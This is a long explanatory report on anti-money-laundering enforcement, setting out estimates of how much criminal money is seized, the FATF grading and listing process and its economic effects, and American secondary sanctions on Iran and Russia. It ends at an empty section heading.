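Fines have grown much larger since Takáts wrote. He cited penalties of $25 million against Riggs Bank and $50 million against AmSouth. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) reports that financial firms paid $36 billion in regulatory fines between 2008 and 2019. In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, as part of a settlement of about $3 billion with several American authorities. The Justice Department said that TD's automated system had failed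 to monitor 92 per cent of the bank's transaction volume for more than six years. Criminals moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them bribed staff with gift cards. Although TD's fine did not punish an honest error of judgement, other banks may still respond to it by reporting more.

American regulators have recently tried to reduce unnecessary reports. In October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that a cash payment close to $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. They also said that banks need not write down their reasons each time they decide not to file. An analyst who has to justify every closed alert may find it easier to report the customer. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that FinCEN credits its own deregulation with $10 billion in savings.

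The European Union is trying to make its anti-money-laundering rules more uniform. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and should supervise about 40 large financial firms directly from 2028. A single regulation will apply across the Union from July 2027, removing many of the differences between national laws. It also provides for a common format for reporting suspicions, which should make reports from different countries easier to combine but doesn't change a bank's incentive to file too many.

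### How much criminal money governments take

Critics of this system usually cite the interception rate, the share of estimated criminal proceeds that the state seizes or confiscates. The best-known critic is Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher and former leader of the country's corporate lawyers' association. In an interview for ACC Docket's *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, he said he had compared countries' own estimates of criminal proceeds with their police data. The rates ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent. New Zealand's was the highest, but Pol considers it overstated because the official estimate of proceeds left out important kinds of crime.

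Others have reached similarly small numbers.

| Estimate | Place and date | Money counted as taken | Share of proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime | World, published 2011 | Seized or frozen | About 0.2% |
| Europol | European Union, 2010 to 2014 | Finally confiscated | 1.1% |
| Levi and Reuter | United States, 2001 | Fines and restitution orders | 0.2%, or perhaps 1 to 3% |
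| Pol (2018) | Several countries | Confiscated | 0.1 to 3.3% |
| Pol (2020) | World, yearly | Intercepted | About 0.1% |

Each estimate divides the money the state took by a guess at what criminals earned. The UN office combined existing studies to estimate that criminals earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009. Europol, the EU's police agency, compared confiscations of about €1.2 billion a year with estimated criminal revenue of about €110 billion. Member countries had frozen about twice as much as they finally confiscated, so counting frozen money instead can double the rate. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's global figure, which compares about $3 billion intercepted with $3 trillion earned.

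Estimates of criminal earnings are very weak. Levi and Reuter trace one American figure for fraud to a survey of 10,000 fraud examiners, fewer than a tenth of whom replied. The survey asked them to guess what percentage of revenue businesses would lose to fraud by their own staff. The median guess was 6 per cent, and someone multiplied that by the country's national income to get about $600 billion. Estimates for drugs are better, but Levi and Reuter think American drug sales in 2000 could have been anywhere from $35 billion to $105 billion.

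The result also depends on which crimes are counted. American criminal earnings in 2000 came to an estimated $779 billion with tax evasion and $224 billion without it. Leaving out tax evasion would make the interception rate three and a half times as high for the same seizures. Many thieves also spend their money immediately and never need to launder it. Levi and Reuter divide $665 million in fines and restitution by $300 billion of laundered money to get a rate of 0.2 per cent. If the laundering that people most care about came to only tens of billions, that rate would be 1 to 3 per cent, which they think might deter some criminals a little.

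In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Levi, Reuter and Haliday concluded that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any one country. Pol accepts much of this. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018) he called some of the data poorly substantiated, and in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) he wrote that his findings "cannot be definitive".

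Still, governments almost certainly confiscate only a small part of what criminals earn. Even if Europol had overestimated criminal revenue tenfold, EU countries would have been confiscating only 11 per cent of the true amount. Pol's further claim, that anti-money-laundering rules barely affect crime, needs different evidence.

Pol did test one version of it. If the rules work better when they cover more professions, the United Kingdom, which covers lawyers, accountants and estate agents, should intercept more than Australia, which at the time covered none of them. He found no material difference. But this is weak evidence, because he had only a handful of countries with unreliable figures. The rates he considers uniformly trivial also differ by a factor of 33.

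### Prices, deterrence and displacement

An interception rate measures only the money that the state takes. It leaves out crimes that people never commit because they couldn't use the proceeds, and what criminals pay to avoid detection. But it also includes money that ordinary police work would have recovered without the rules.

Levi and Reuter suggest treating laundering as a market with a price. In their example, a cocaine wholesaler earns $10 million a year. New rules make laundering riskier, so he now has to pay a launderer 10 per cent and keeps $9 million. If $10 million was barely enough to justify the risks, he will have to charge more. His customers pass on the increase, and people buy less cocaine, even if the state has seized none of his money.

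The price of laundering could matter much more than seizures. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5 to 15 per cent of the amount laundered. A criminal who pays 10 per cent loses about nine times the 1.1 per cent that EU countries confiscated. Levi and Reuter argue that without any rules the price would be low, because a criminal could take any amount of cash to a bank without being questioned.

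But prices can't yet settle the argument either. Many criminals launder their own money, for example by buying a small business, so there is no fee to measure. A lower price might also mean that clumsy launderers had replaced cautious ones. Levi and Reuter found hardly any systematic evidence of how the rules had changed laundering methods or prices. They tentatively concluded that the rules had not greatly reduced crime but had helped to convict some offenders who would otherwise have escaped.

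The effect on terrorism is probably smaller still. Levi and Reuter estimate that the direct costs of the 2004 Madrid bombing and the July 2005 London bombings together were not much more than $10,000. Payments that small look like ordinary household spending. Monitoring may help investigators trace a suspect's contacts, but it is unlikely to stop a group from funding an attack.

Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (2020), studied what happened after Colombia introduced stricter monitoring by banks in 2008. Deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less in other towns, including those with little or no trafficking. Small firms that borrowed from these banks invested less, sold less and employed fewer people.

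The fall in deposits suggests that the rules drove drug money out of banks. It doesn't show that traffickers sold fewer drugs, because they may have kept the money in cash or put it into property. An interception rate also wouldn't reveal the harm to small firms. These firms were harmed because their banks had lost a source of funds, not because they had broken any rule or been refused as suspicious customers.

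Other research suggests that launderers also move abroad. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes work by the economist Alessandro Peri and a co-author on how international rules can reduce laundering in one part of the world while increasing it in another. Levi and Reuter mention anecdotal evidence from Ireland, where tougher action against criminal assets seems to have prompted some drug traffickers to move to Britain and the Netherlands. This displacement follows from the cheapest-route rule, and because of it, a study of a single country could make anti-laundering rules look much more effective than they are worldwide.

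### The cost of compliance

Pol compares the $3 billion that governments intercept each year with compliance costs of more than $300 billion. Levi agrees that the costs far exceed the money recovered, and notes that private firms bear most of them. But the cost figure is no more reliable than the estimates of criminal proceeds, and recovered money is a poor measure of the benefit because it leaves out any crime the rules prevent. If the rules prevented even a tenth of $3 trillion in crime, criminals would earn $300 billion less each year. There is no good evidence that the rules achieve this, but comparing costs with seizures can't rule it out.

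In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported much smaller direct costs at the 11 banks it examined. Complying with anti-money-laundering law accounted for about 2 per cent of operating expenses in 2018 at each of the three smallest banks, and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Checking customers' identities made up 29 per cent of the total cost, and reporting 28 per cent. Eleven banks can't represent the whole industry, and these figures leave out the cost to customers.

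The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion on this work in 2017 and employed more than 14,000 people to do it. That comes to about $3,750 for every suspicious activity report they filed, although the money also paid for identity checks, software and millions of currency reports. The industry has an interest in making its burden look heavy, but its figures suggest that writing reports is not the main expense. FinCEN once estimated that a report takes between half an hour and three hours. At that rate, all 4.8 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year would have required about 1,300 to 8,000 people working full time. The 19 banks alone employed more people than that in 2017, since staff also have to review the alerts that don't lead to a report.

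Stolen money is far easier to recover when a victim identifies the payment. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks financial intelligence units in other countries to freeze money that fraudsters have just sent abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million through the programme. FinCEN's partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to the victims. These were cases that someone noticed and reported in time, so they are not typical of fraud. But investigators didn't have to pick out one criminal payment among thousands of lawful ones, because a victim had already identified it. When an AI agent buys server time and pays its bill, neither side has been cheated, so nobody is likely to report the payment.

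## FATF standards and country lists

FinCEN can ask other countries to freeze stolen money because almost all of them have their own financial intelligence unit. They have one largely because FATF expects it. FATF isn't based on a treaty, and it can't fine banks or take governments to court. The G7 countries set it up in 1989. It has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies that work in much the same way.

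Countries face some diplomatic pressure to follow the FATF standards. The UN Security Council has urged every state to do so since 2005, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses countries against them. But a government can easily promise to follow a standard without doing so, so FATF relies mostly on publicity. It grades each country and names the weakest, and foreign banks and investors then decide how to treat them.

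### Grading laws and results

The standards consist of 40 Recommendations. Recommendation 10 covers banks' checks on their customers, and Recommendation 20 covers reports of suspicious transactions. Under others, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, or freeze terrorists' assets. Each government writes the Recommendations into its own law, so banks in Nairobi and Hanoi ask new customers much the same questions.

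FATF then sends assessors, mostly officials from other governments, to review the country. They read its laws, interview its police, regulators and banks, and give it two sets of grades. For technical compliance, which mainly concerns laws and powers, they grade the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, which concerns results, they grade it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "Immediate Outcomes". These include confiscating criminals' money and preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. A country with an excellent confiscation law could still get a low effectiveness grade for confiscation if its prosecutors never used the law.

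The fifth and current round of reviews began in 2024 and puts more weight on results. By the end of October 2026, FATF had adopted reports on nine of its members: Belgium, Malaysia, Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada, Türkiye, Mexico and the United States. AMLP Forum, a compliance website, describes a six-year cycle in which a country has three years to fix its main weaknesses or face possible listing.

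### From a poor review to the grey list

Most countries on the current lists were added through criteria set out in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. A country faces further scrutiny for weak laws if assessors rate it non-compliant or only partially compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or on three of six core ones. It faces the same scrutiny for poor results if it scores low on at least six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on at least nine, including two lows.

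Countries with mediocre systems can avoid scrutiny under these thresholds. A country rated moderate on all 11 outcomes would not face scrutiny for those ratings, because none of them is low. The six core Recommendations also exclude the one on company ownership, so a country can fail it completely without coming close to being listed.

A country can face scrutiny because of a bad review, because it refuses to let its review be published, or because another government nominates it over a specific threat. The United States nominated Pakistan over terrorist financing, and Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022.

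After a poor review, a country normally has a year to improve. If FATF thinks it has done too little, the two sides agree on an action plan, and the country's senior politicians must commit to it. FATF then adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list.

allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes how one country recently went through this process. FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024. Over the next 20 months, the government gave investigators better access to records of who owned companies, supervised banks more closely and worked more with foreign police. It also had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions, so new laws alone would not have been enough. On 19 June 2026, FATF decided that the country had substantially completed its plan. Inspectors then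 visited to check that the reforms were under way and likely to last. FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Countries with more serious weaknesses go on the black list, formally "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". FATF asks other countries to apply enhanced due diligence to them, meaning extra checks on customers and where their money comes from. In the worst cases it asks for countermeasures, such as limits on business with the country's banks.

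| List in November 2026 | Jurisdictions | What FATF asks others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list (18) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the weaknesses into account when judging risk |
| Black list | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence |
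| Black list | Iran, North Korea | Apply countermeasures |

FATF could change its lists again soon. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), FATF has told Myanmar, partly because of the scam operations based there, that it will consider countermeasures unless the country makes further progress by February 2027. Vietnam has the same deadline to show tangible improvement.

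### How a warning becomes a penalty

Kenya and Vietnam are both on the grey list, so the furniture importer in Nairobi who buys from Hanoi is paying from one listed country to another. The listing doesn't forbid the payment. In its June grey-list statement, FATF (2026) said it was not calling for enhanced due diligence on these countries and that its standards did not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. It also asked governments not to disrupt aid or the money migrants send home.

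But the importer's bank still needs a correspondent in New York, and the correspondent has to decide whether the account is worth keeping. Suppose the correspondent earns $40,000 a year from the account and spends $30,000 on running it. If the listing leads it to spend another $15,000 on checks, it loses $5,000 a year. It can raise its fees or close the account, even if it has no complaint about the Nairobi bank. Either way, the importer bears part of the cost of weaknesses in Kenya's prosecutors and regulators. A large bank could spread the extra cost over thousands of payments, so small banks and their customers are likely to suffer most.

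Countries differ in how much of this penalty comes from the market and how much from law. FinCEN tells American banks to consider FATF's lists when they assess risk, but grey-listing alone does not oblige them to run enhanced checks on every customer with a link to the listed country. The European Union has its own list, which largely follows FATF's and makes extra checks compulsory. Côte d'Ivoire, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were still on the EU list after FATF removed them from its grey list (Minfin, *FATF исключила Монако и еще три страны из серого списка*, 2026), so European banks had to continue the extra checks.

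Britain used to require enhanced checks for customers in grey-listed countries too. Since 30 June 2026, the automatic requirement has covered only black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British firms must still apply enhanced checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. The change could help separate the effect of the law from that of the market. If British payments to grey-listed countries recover and those from the EU don't, the legal requirement probably caused much of the harm.

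### What listing costs a country

The largest published estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold. They compared the foreign capital that emerging and developing countries received while on the grey list with what they received while off it, using data from 2000 to 2017. To account for other influences on investment, such as growth, interest rates and political stability, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that selects the most useful control variables from a long list of candidates.

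They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Direct investment, such as building a factory, fell by about 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, chiefly loans and deposits, by 3.6 per cent. They estimated each figure separately, so the parts don't add up to the total.

These effects are very large for a list that doesn't order anyone to do anything, and the estimates may be too high. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also put investors off. Lasso can adjust only for measured factors, so if a government was becoming more corrupt in ways the data missed, the method would wrongly attribute some of the damage to the list.

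In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse studied whether the lists that FATF began to publish in 2010 changed what governments did. Listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF wanted. International banks also lent less to them, which supports her argument that markets enforce FATF's standards. Thailand, for example, had a new law on terrorist financing a year after FATF moved it to a harsher category in February 2012. FATF ended its monitoring of the country in June 2013.

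The evidence that listed countries change their laws is stronger than the evidence for why they do. These countries also receive an action plan, expert advice and repeated visits, and their ministers have to explain themselves to other governments. Any of these could speed up legislation. But Morse's comparison may understate FATF's influence, because some countries change their laws during the one-year grace period and are never listed.

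Payment records suggest that the economic damage is smaller. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used data on Swift messages. After a country was added to the grey list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 7 to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change. They found only limited evidence that the black list had any effect, though it has always contained few countries, and some of those were already under heavy sanctions. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, found no general fall in capital flows to listed countries.

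These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. In an invented country with a GDP of $100 billion and a million payments a year from abroad, a fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP would be $7.6 billion. The country could lose that much if 20 loans and factories worth $380 million each were cancelled, and the number of payments would hardly change. Conversely, thousands of small traders and families could lose their usual way of receiving money without any visible effect on national investment.

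Timing may also explain part of the difference. Banks can read a bad review long before FATF lists the country, so some will have reacted already, and a study that looks for a sudden change on the day of listing will miss those reactions. The kind of country matters too. A developing economy that needs foreign loans has a lot to lose from being listed, whereas an offshore centre may have customers who like its lax rules and aren't bothered by a warning about them.

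A loss of 7.6 per cent of GDP is probably not typical, since other researchers find modest effects or none. Listing probably does some economic harm in most cases, but the amount varies widely and nobody has measured it well. Governments seem to fear being listed anyway, which may be enough to make them change their laws.

The Swift data also cast doubt on whether the list stops dirty money. Criminals who launder money through a country's weak banks eventually need to send much of it abroad, but Collin, Cook and Soramäki found no change in the number of payments leaving listed countries. Although payment counts don't distinguish criminal payments from legal ones, a list that mainly reduces payments into a country could hurt its exporters more than its launderers.

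### Good laws and poor results

Countries have become much better at passing the laws that FATF wants. In a 2022 report on the state of compliance, FATF judged that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76 per cent of what the Recommendations require, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other private firms to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

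The gap is widest in the poorest countries. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest grade, as The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports. A parliament can copy a model law in a few months, but training investigators to follow money through five companies takes years, and a poor country may have more urgent needs.

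A good effectiveness grade doesn't prove that there is less crime either. In many of its action plans, FATF asks for more investigations, prosecutions or reports of suspicion. Monaco, for example, had to seize more property suspected to come from crime. These measures are more informative than a count of laws, but they record only how active the authorities are. A government could satisfy FATF by prosecuting many small cases while the large launderers carried on. FATF has the same difficulty as Pol and his critics, because nobody knows how much criminal money there was to begin with.

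### Weak states and large financial centres

Critics have long complained that FATF lists countries with little power and spares the places that hold most of the world's money. The current grey list partly supports this complaint, since none of its 18 jurisdictions is a FATF member in its own right. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021. FATF notes that all of Haiti's deadlines have expired, but acknowledges the country's difficult security situation. More pressure from foreign banks seems unlikely to help Haiti prosecute launderers.

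The criteria could produce this result without political favouritism, because they measure the quality of a country's controls and not the amount of criminal money passing through it. Suppose criminals own 20 per cent of the $1 billion that crosses a small country's borders and 0.5 per cent of the $1 trillion that crosses a large financial centre's. The small country has far worse controls, but it handles $200 million of criminal money while the large centre handles $5 billion.

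The United States shows that a large financial centre can have serious failings and still avoid the grey list. FATF's 2016 review gave it the lowest possible grade both for its rules on company ownership and for their results, but it stayed off the list because it did well in other areas. FATF raised the grade for the rules in 2024, before the Treasury abandoned most of the register of owners.

Politics probably also plays some part. FATF's members decide by consensus, so a country with allies among them has some protection. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

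The criticism can be overstated. FATF has grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. It has also grey-listed the United Arab Emirates and Monaco, which are rich, and the British Virgin Islands, where many of the world's shell companies are registered. All of these are less powerful than the United States or Britain, but they still have some influence.

In October 2024 FATF (2024) responded by changing which countries it reviews first. A country that meets the criteria for scrutiny now gets priority if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector holds more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion. The least developed countries get priority only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they can have two years to improve instead of one. FATF expects these changes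 to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce simpler, tailored assessments for such countries.

The new rules address only half of the complaint. They should keep more weak states off the list, but a large financial centre still has to fail its review before its size counts against it. They also apply only to the new round, so they have not yet helped countries listed after earlier reviews. FATF is due to publish its report on the United States in December 2026. If assessors again find serious failings on company ownership and the country again faces no listing, the critics will have a stronger case.

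### FATF on artificial intelligence

FATF's main publication on AI is *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, a short study from December 2025. Much of it concerns deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures, video or sound that imitate a real person. Deepfakes threaten customer checks because many banks now verify new customers by video or facial recognition. In one country, criminals combined stolen identity documents with details of their own to create "hybrid" people, then used these identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. The study recommends better tests of whether a live person is in front of the camera, and closer attention to how the account is used afterwards. Warning signs include several apparently unrelated customers using the same device, and an IP address that doesn't match the customer's profile.

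Some of those signs might also reveal an AI agent that runs many accounts. But a lawful company that operates agents for thousands of customers could look the same, since all its agents might connect from the same few servers.

When it announced the study, FATF (2025) named AI agents among the technologies that criminals can exploit, which treats an agent as a tool that someone uses. Under the existing Recommendations, a bank should already refuse an account to an agent with no one behind it, because there is no beneficial owner to identify. To get an account, such an agent would have to borrow a real person's identity, as the North Korean programmers did, or invent one with a deepfake.

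An account is harder to deal with when its real, verified owner has handed control to software, or lost it. FATF could add a duty for banks to detect this to its standards, but its record suggests that countries would be slow to adopt it. It extended its standards to crypto firms in 2019, and in October 2026 it was still launching extra reviews of countries that had not properly applied them.

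## Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

FATF names countries with weak controls against money laundering and leaves banks to decide how to respond. The United States can threaten foreign banks directly. According to Kenyon's *Secondary Sanctions*, Washington made them choose in December 2023 between dealing with companies that supply the Russian military and keeping their access to dollars.

### How the threat works

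Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealings with sanctioned parties that primary sanctions don't cover. Primary sanctions bind Americans and anyone who does business in or through the United States. They stop a bank in New York from handling a payment for a Russian factory on the American sanctions list, but not a bank in Istanbul if the payment never passes through the United States.

Suppose a company in Istanbul sells $100,000 worth of machine parts to the factory. Turkish law allows the sale, the factory pays in roubles, and no American is involved. Washington can't order the company's bank to refuse the payment. But the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, can order the bank's correspondents in New York to close or restrict its accounts. The bank could then no longer clear dollars for any of its customers, including those who have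 never sold anything to Russia. OFAC could also put the bank itself on the sanctions list, and Americans would then have to freeze its property and stop dealing with it. JD Supra's *OFAC Amends SDN and SSI List Entries to Incorporate Secondary Sanctions Warnings* points out that the bank runs this risk whatever currency the factory pays in.

The bank therefore has to compare a small gain with a large possible loss. It will turn such exporters away if

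*p × L > g*

where *p* is the chance that OFAC punishes it, *L* is what it would lose, and *g* is its profit from these customers. In an invented example, a large bank earns $2 million a year from exporters who sell to Russia and would lose $400 million without its dollar accounts. It should drop the exporters if the chance of punishment is more than 0.5 per cent a year. A small bank that earns the same $2 million but would lose only $4 million can keep them until the chance reaches 50 per cent.

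The case against BNP Paribas involved primary sanctions, although people often cite the bank as a victim of secondary sanctions. In 2014 the French bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. It had moved dollars through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and had kept their names out of payment messages so that American banks wouldn't notice. According to Mondaq's *Too Big To Sanction*, a foreign bank breaks American sanctions if it causes an American bank to process a forbidden payment. BNP could have avoided this liability by keeping the payments out of the United States, but the Istanbul bank has already done that and still risks secondary sanctions.

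### Why the United States has this power

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace this power to the shape of financial networks. A bank that wants to reach many others opens an account where most of them already have one, which makes that hub more useful to the next bank. Over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, most of them in the United States and other rich Western countries. The firms that built the hubs wanted efficiency and profit, but they also gave governments a way to coerce people abroad.

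A government with legal authority over a hub can demand information about what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Both require suitable laws and institutions as well as a hub on the government's territory. In their view, the United States can collect information from internet hubs but lacks the domestic institutions to make those hubs cut off another country, whereas in finance it has both the hubs and the laws to do so.

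Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected several rival hubs to develop and dependence to become more mutual. Farrell and Newman reply that leaving a hub is hard even for those who resent it. A bank that leaves on its own loses its connections to the banks that stay, so a rival hub needs many banks to move together.

Swift is a harder case because it is a Belgian cooperative. Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its allies could shut banks out of Swift as long as they agreed. They agreed in March 2012, and Swift disconnected Iranian banks under an EU decision. In November 2018 the EU wanted Iran to stay connected, but Swift suspended several Iranian banks after the US Treasury warned that Swift could face sanctions. In that case, Swift's exposure to the United States mattered more than European consent.

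### Iran after 2018

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, including those on foreigners who did business with Iran. European governments wanted to save the agreement, which depended on their companies continuing to trade with Iran.

In August 2018 the EU updated its 1996 blocking statute to cover the American measures. The statute forbids European firms to comply with listed foreign sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. Many firms left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total. It had spent less than €40 million on an Iranian gas project, whereas American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of Total's financing and Americans owned more than 30 per cent of its shares. EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about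 €5 billion in 2019.

The statute failed because it couldn't protect these firms from losing American financing and business. An EU law can penalize Total for leaving Iran, but it can't make an American bank lend to Total. A firm can also say that it left for commercial reasons, which is hard to disprove. But in a 2021 case about Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, which had cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the evidence suggests a firm was obeying American sanctions, the firm has to prove that it wasn't. However, the court also told judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would cost the firm too much, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States. Even the EU's own European Investment Bank, which borrows heavily on international markets, refused to lend in Iran.

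Britain, France and Germany then tried to avoid bank payments between Europe and Iran altogether. In January 2019 they set up a company called INSTEX to match payments within Europe to payments within Iran. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German one in euros, and inside Iran the medicine's buyer would pay the pistachio grower in rials.

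INSTEX could offset payments for European exports to Iran only against payments for imports of equal value. If European firms sold €400 million of goods to Iran and bought €100 million, it could match only €100 million, and someone would have to lend Iran the other €300 million. European oil purchases could have closed the gap, but they ended in May 2019, when Washington cancelled its waivers. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, European governments never worked out how to supply the missing euros, and some finance ministries and central banks resisted helping at all.

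INSTEX completed one transaction, a payment of about €500,000 for blood-treatment medicine in March 2020. American sanctions exempted this kind of trade, but many banks refused to handle it. The shareholders closed the company in 2023. Britain, France and Germany said in *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (UK government, 2023) that European exporters had wanted to use the channel and that Iran had blocked every later proposal. An Iranian spokesman replied, according to Financial Tribune, that Europe had never put money or long-term credit into it. Both complaints may be true, since Iran had little reason to cooperate with a channel that couldn't pay for its oil.

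### Executive Order 14114 and Russia

Before December 2023, Western trade bans had reduced Russia's imports, but rerouting had made up for much of the loss. Makarin, Nigmatulina and their co-authors (2025) found that Russian imports of banned goods from sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent, while total imports of those goods fell by only 27 per cent through 2023. Much of the difference came through third countries, whose banks handled the payments.

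On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions. Koning (2024) reports that the Treasury listed around 1,200 people and companies that supported Russia's military industry. A foreign bank that dealt with any of them could lose its American accounts, although it could still serve other Russians, including many under ordinary sanctions. Under the Iran sanctions, American officials had to show that a bank knew what it was doing, according to Koning's blog, Moneyness (2024). The 2023 order also covered banks that acted "knowingly or unknowingly" (Akin Gump, *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*, 2024), so a bank couldn't protect itself by not checking whom it dealt with.

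In June 2024 OFAC extended the threat of secondary sanctions to significant dealings with anyone sanctioned under the main Russia order (Fernandez and Caballero 2024, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*). That added several thousand names, including Russia's largest banks. A foreign bank could now be at risk even if it financed nothing military.

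Banks reacted long before OFAC punished any of them. In May 2024, Kasyanchuk's *Secondary sanctions & Russia's falling imports* reported that Turkish banks were demanding extra checks and that some payments through Chinese banks were taking six months. *Russia's weak spot*, by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, reported that by September banks in China, Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan were increasingly refusing Russian payments. Banks in the United Arab Emirates rejected payments for Chinese electronics if the final buyer was Russian. Some Chinese banks treated all yuan that had passed through Russia as tainted. Although the order was aimed at military supplies, importers of clothing and cars had trouble too.

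A second wave of refusals followed OFAC's sanctions of 21 November 2024 on Gazprombank, Russia's main remaining channel for international payments, and more than 50 other Russian financial institutions. According to Euromaidan Press' *More Chinese banks cut ties with sanctioned Russian financial institutions* (2024), a Russian executive said most Chinese banks had already dropped the newly sanctioned institutions. Bank of Kunlun, which many Russian importers used, also told clients it would stop taking payments. Its decision is surprising because the US had already barred it from American correspondent accounts in 2012 over Iran. The bank may have feared a full freeze on its property, or trouble for its parent, China's largest state oil company.

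The effect on trade was smaller and shorter than the effect on banks.

| Exports to Russia from | Period in 2024 | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | January and February | +12.5% | Kasyanchuk |
| China | March | −14.2% | Kasyanchuk |
| China | April | −13% | Kasyanchuk |
| China | August | +10% | Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński |
| Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan | January to July | about −20% each | Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński |
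| Kazakhstan (machinery and vehicles only) | January to March | −57% | Kasyanchuk |
| Kyrgyzstan | January to March | +0.7% | Kasyanchuk |

The fall in Chinese exports lasted about two months. Trade between China and Russia still rose slightly in 2024 as a whole, from $240 billion to $245 billion, according to Ribakova's *Export Controls and Technology Transfer* (2025). The decline lasted longer in Turkey and Kazakhstan, whose companies depend more on Western customers and had been reselling Western goods. OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* (2025) judged that pressure on countries like Turkey had largely worked for this reason. Kyrgyzstan's government was close to Moscow and less afraid of sanctions.

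These are simple comparisons with the previous year, so they don't isolate the effect of the order. Russia's total imports fell by about 8 per cent in the first eight months of 2024, but its central bank also blamed high interest rates, a weak rouble and full warehouses. China's exports to Russia had risen by 47 per cent in 2023 and were unlikely to keep growing at that rate. Still, the timing and the types of goods affected suggest that the threat mattered. Chinese sales of sensitive products such as lathes and excavators seem to have weakened more than trade in general. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 27/2024* (2024) also found that Russian imports of many high-priority goods began to decline as monitoring increased.

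The causal evidence is better for an earlier measure, the EU's removal of Russian banks from Swift in 2022. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, studied its effects using records of individual Russian shipments. After the first round, EU exports to Russia fell by 24 per cent and Chinese exports by less than 5 per cent, on top of the effect of trade bans. The second round cut the number of Russian firms that imported anything by 13 per cent. Trade with non-Western countries held up better partly because firms there switched to yuan and other currencies. Unlike those removals, EO 14114 can also reach a bank that handles payments in yuan, but only if the bank has something to lose in the United States.

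### Small banks and middlemen

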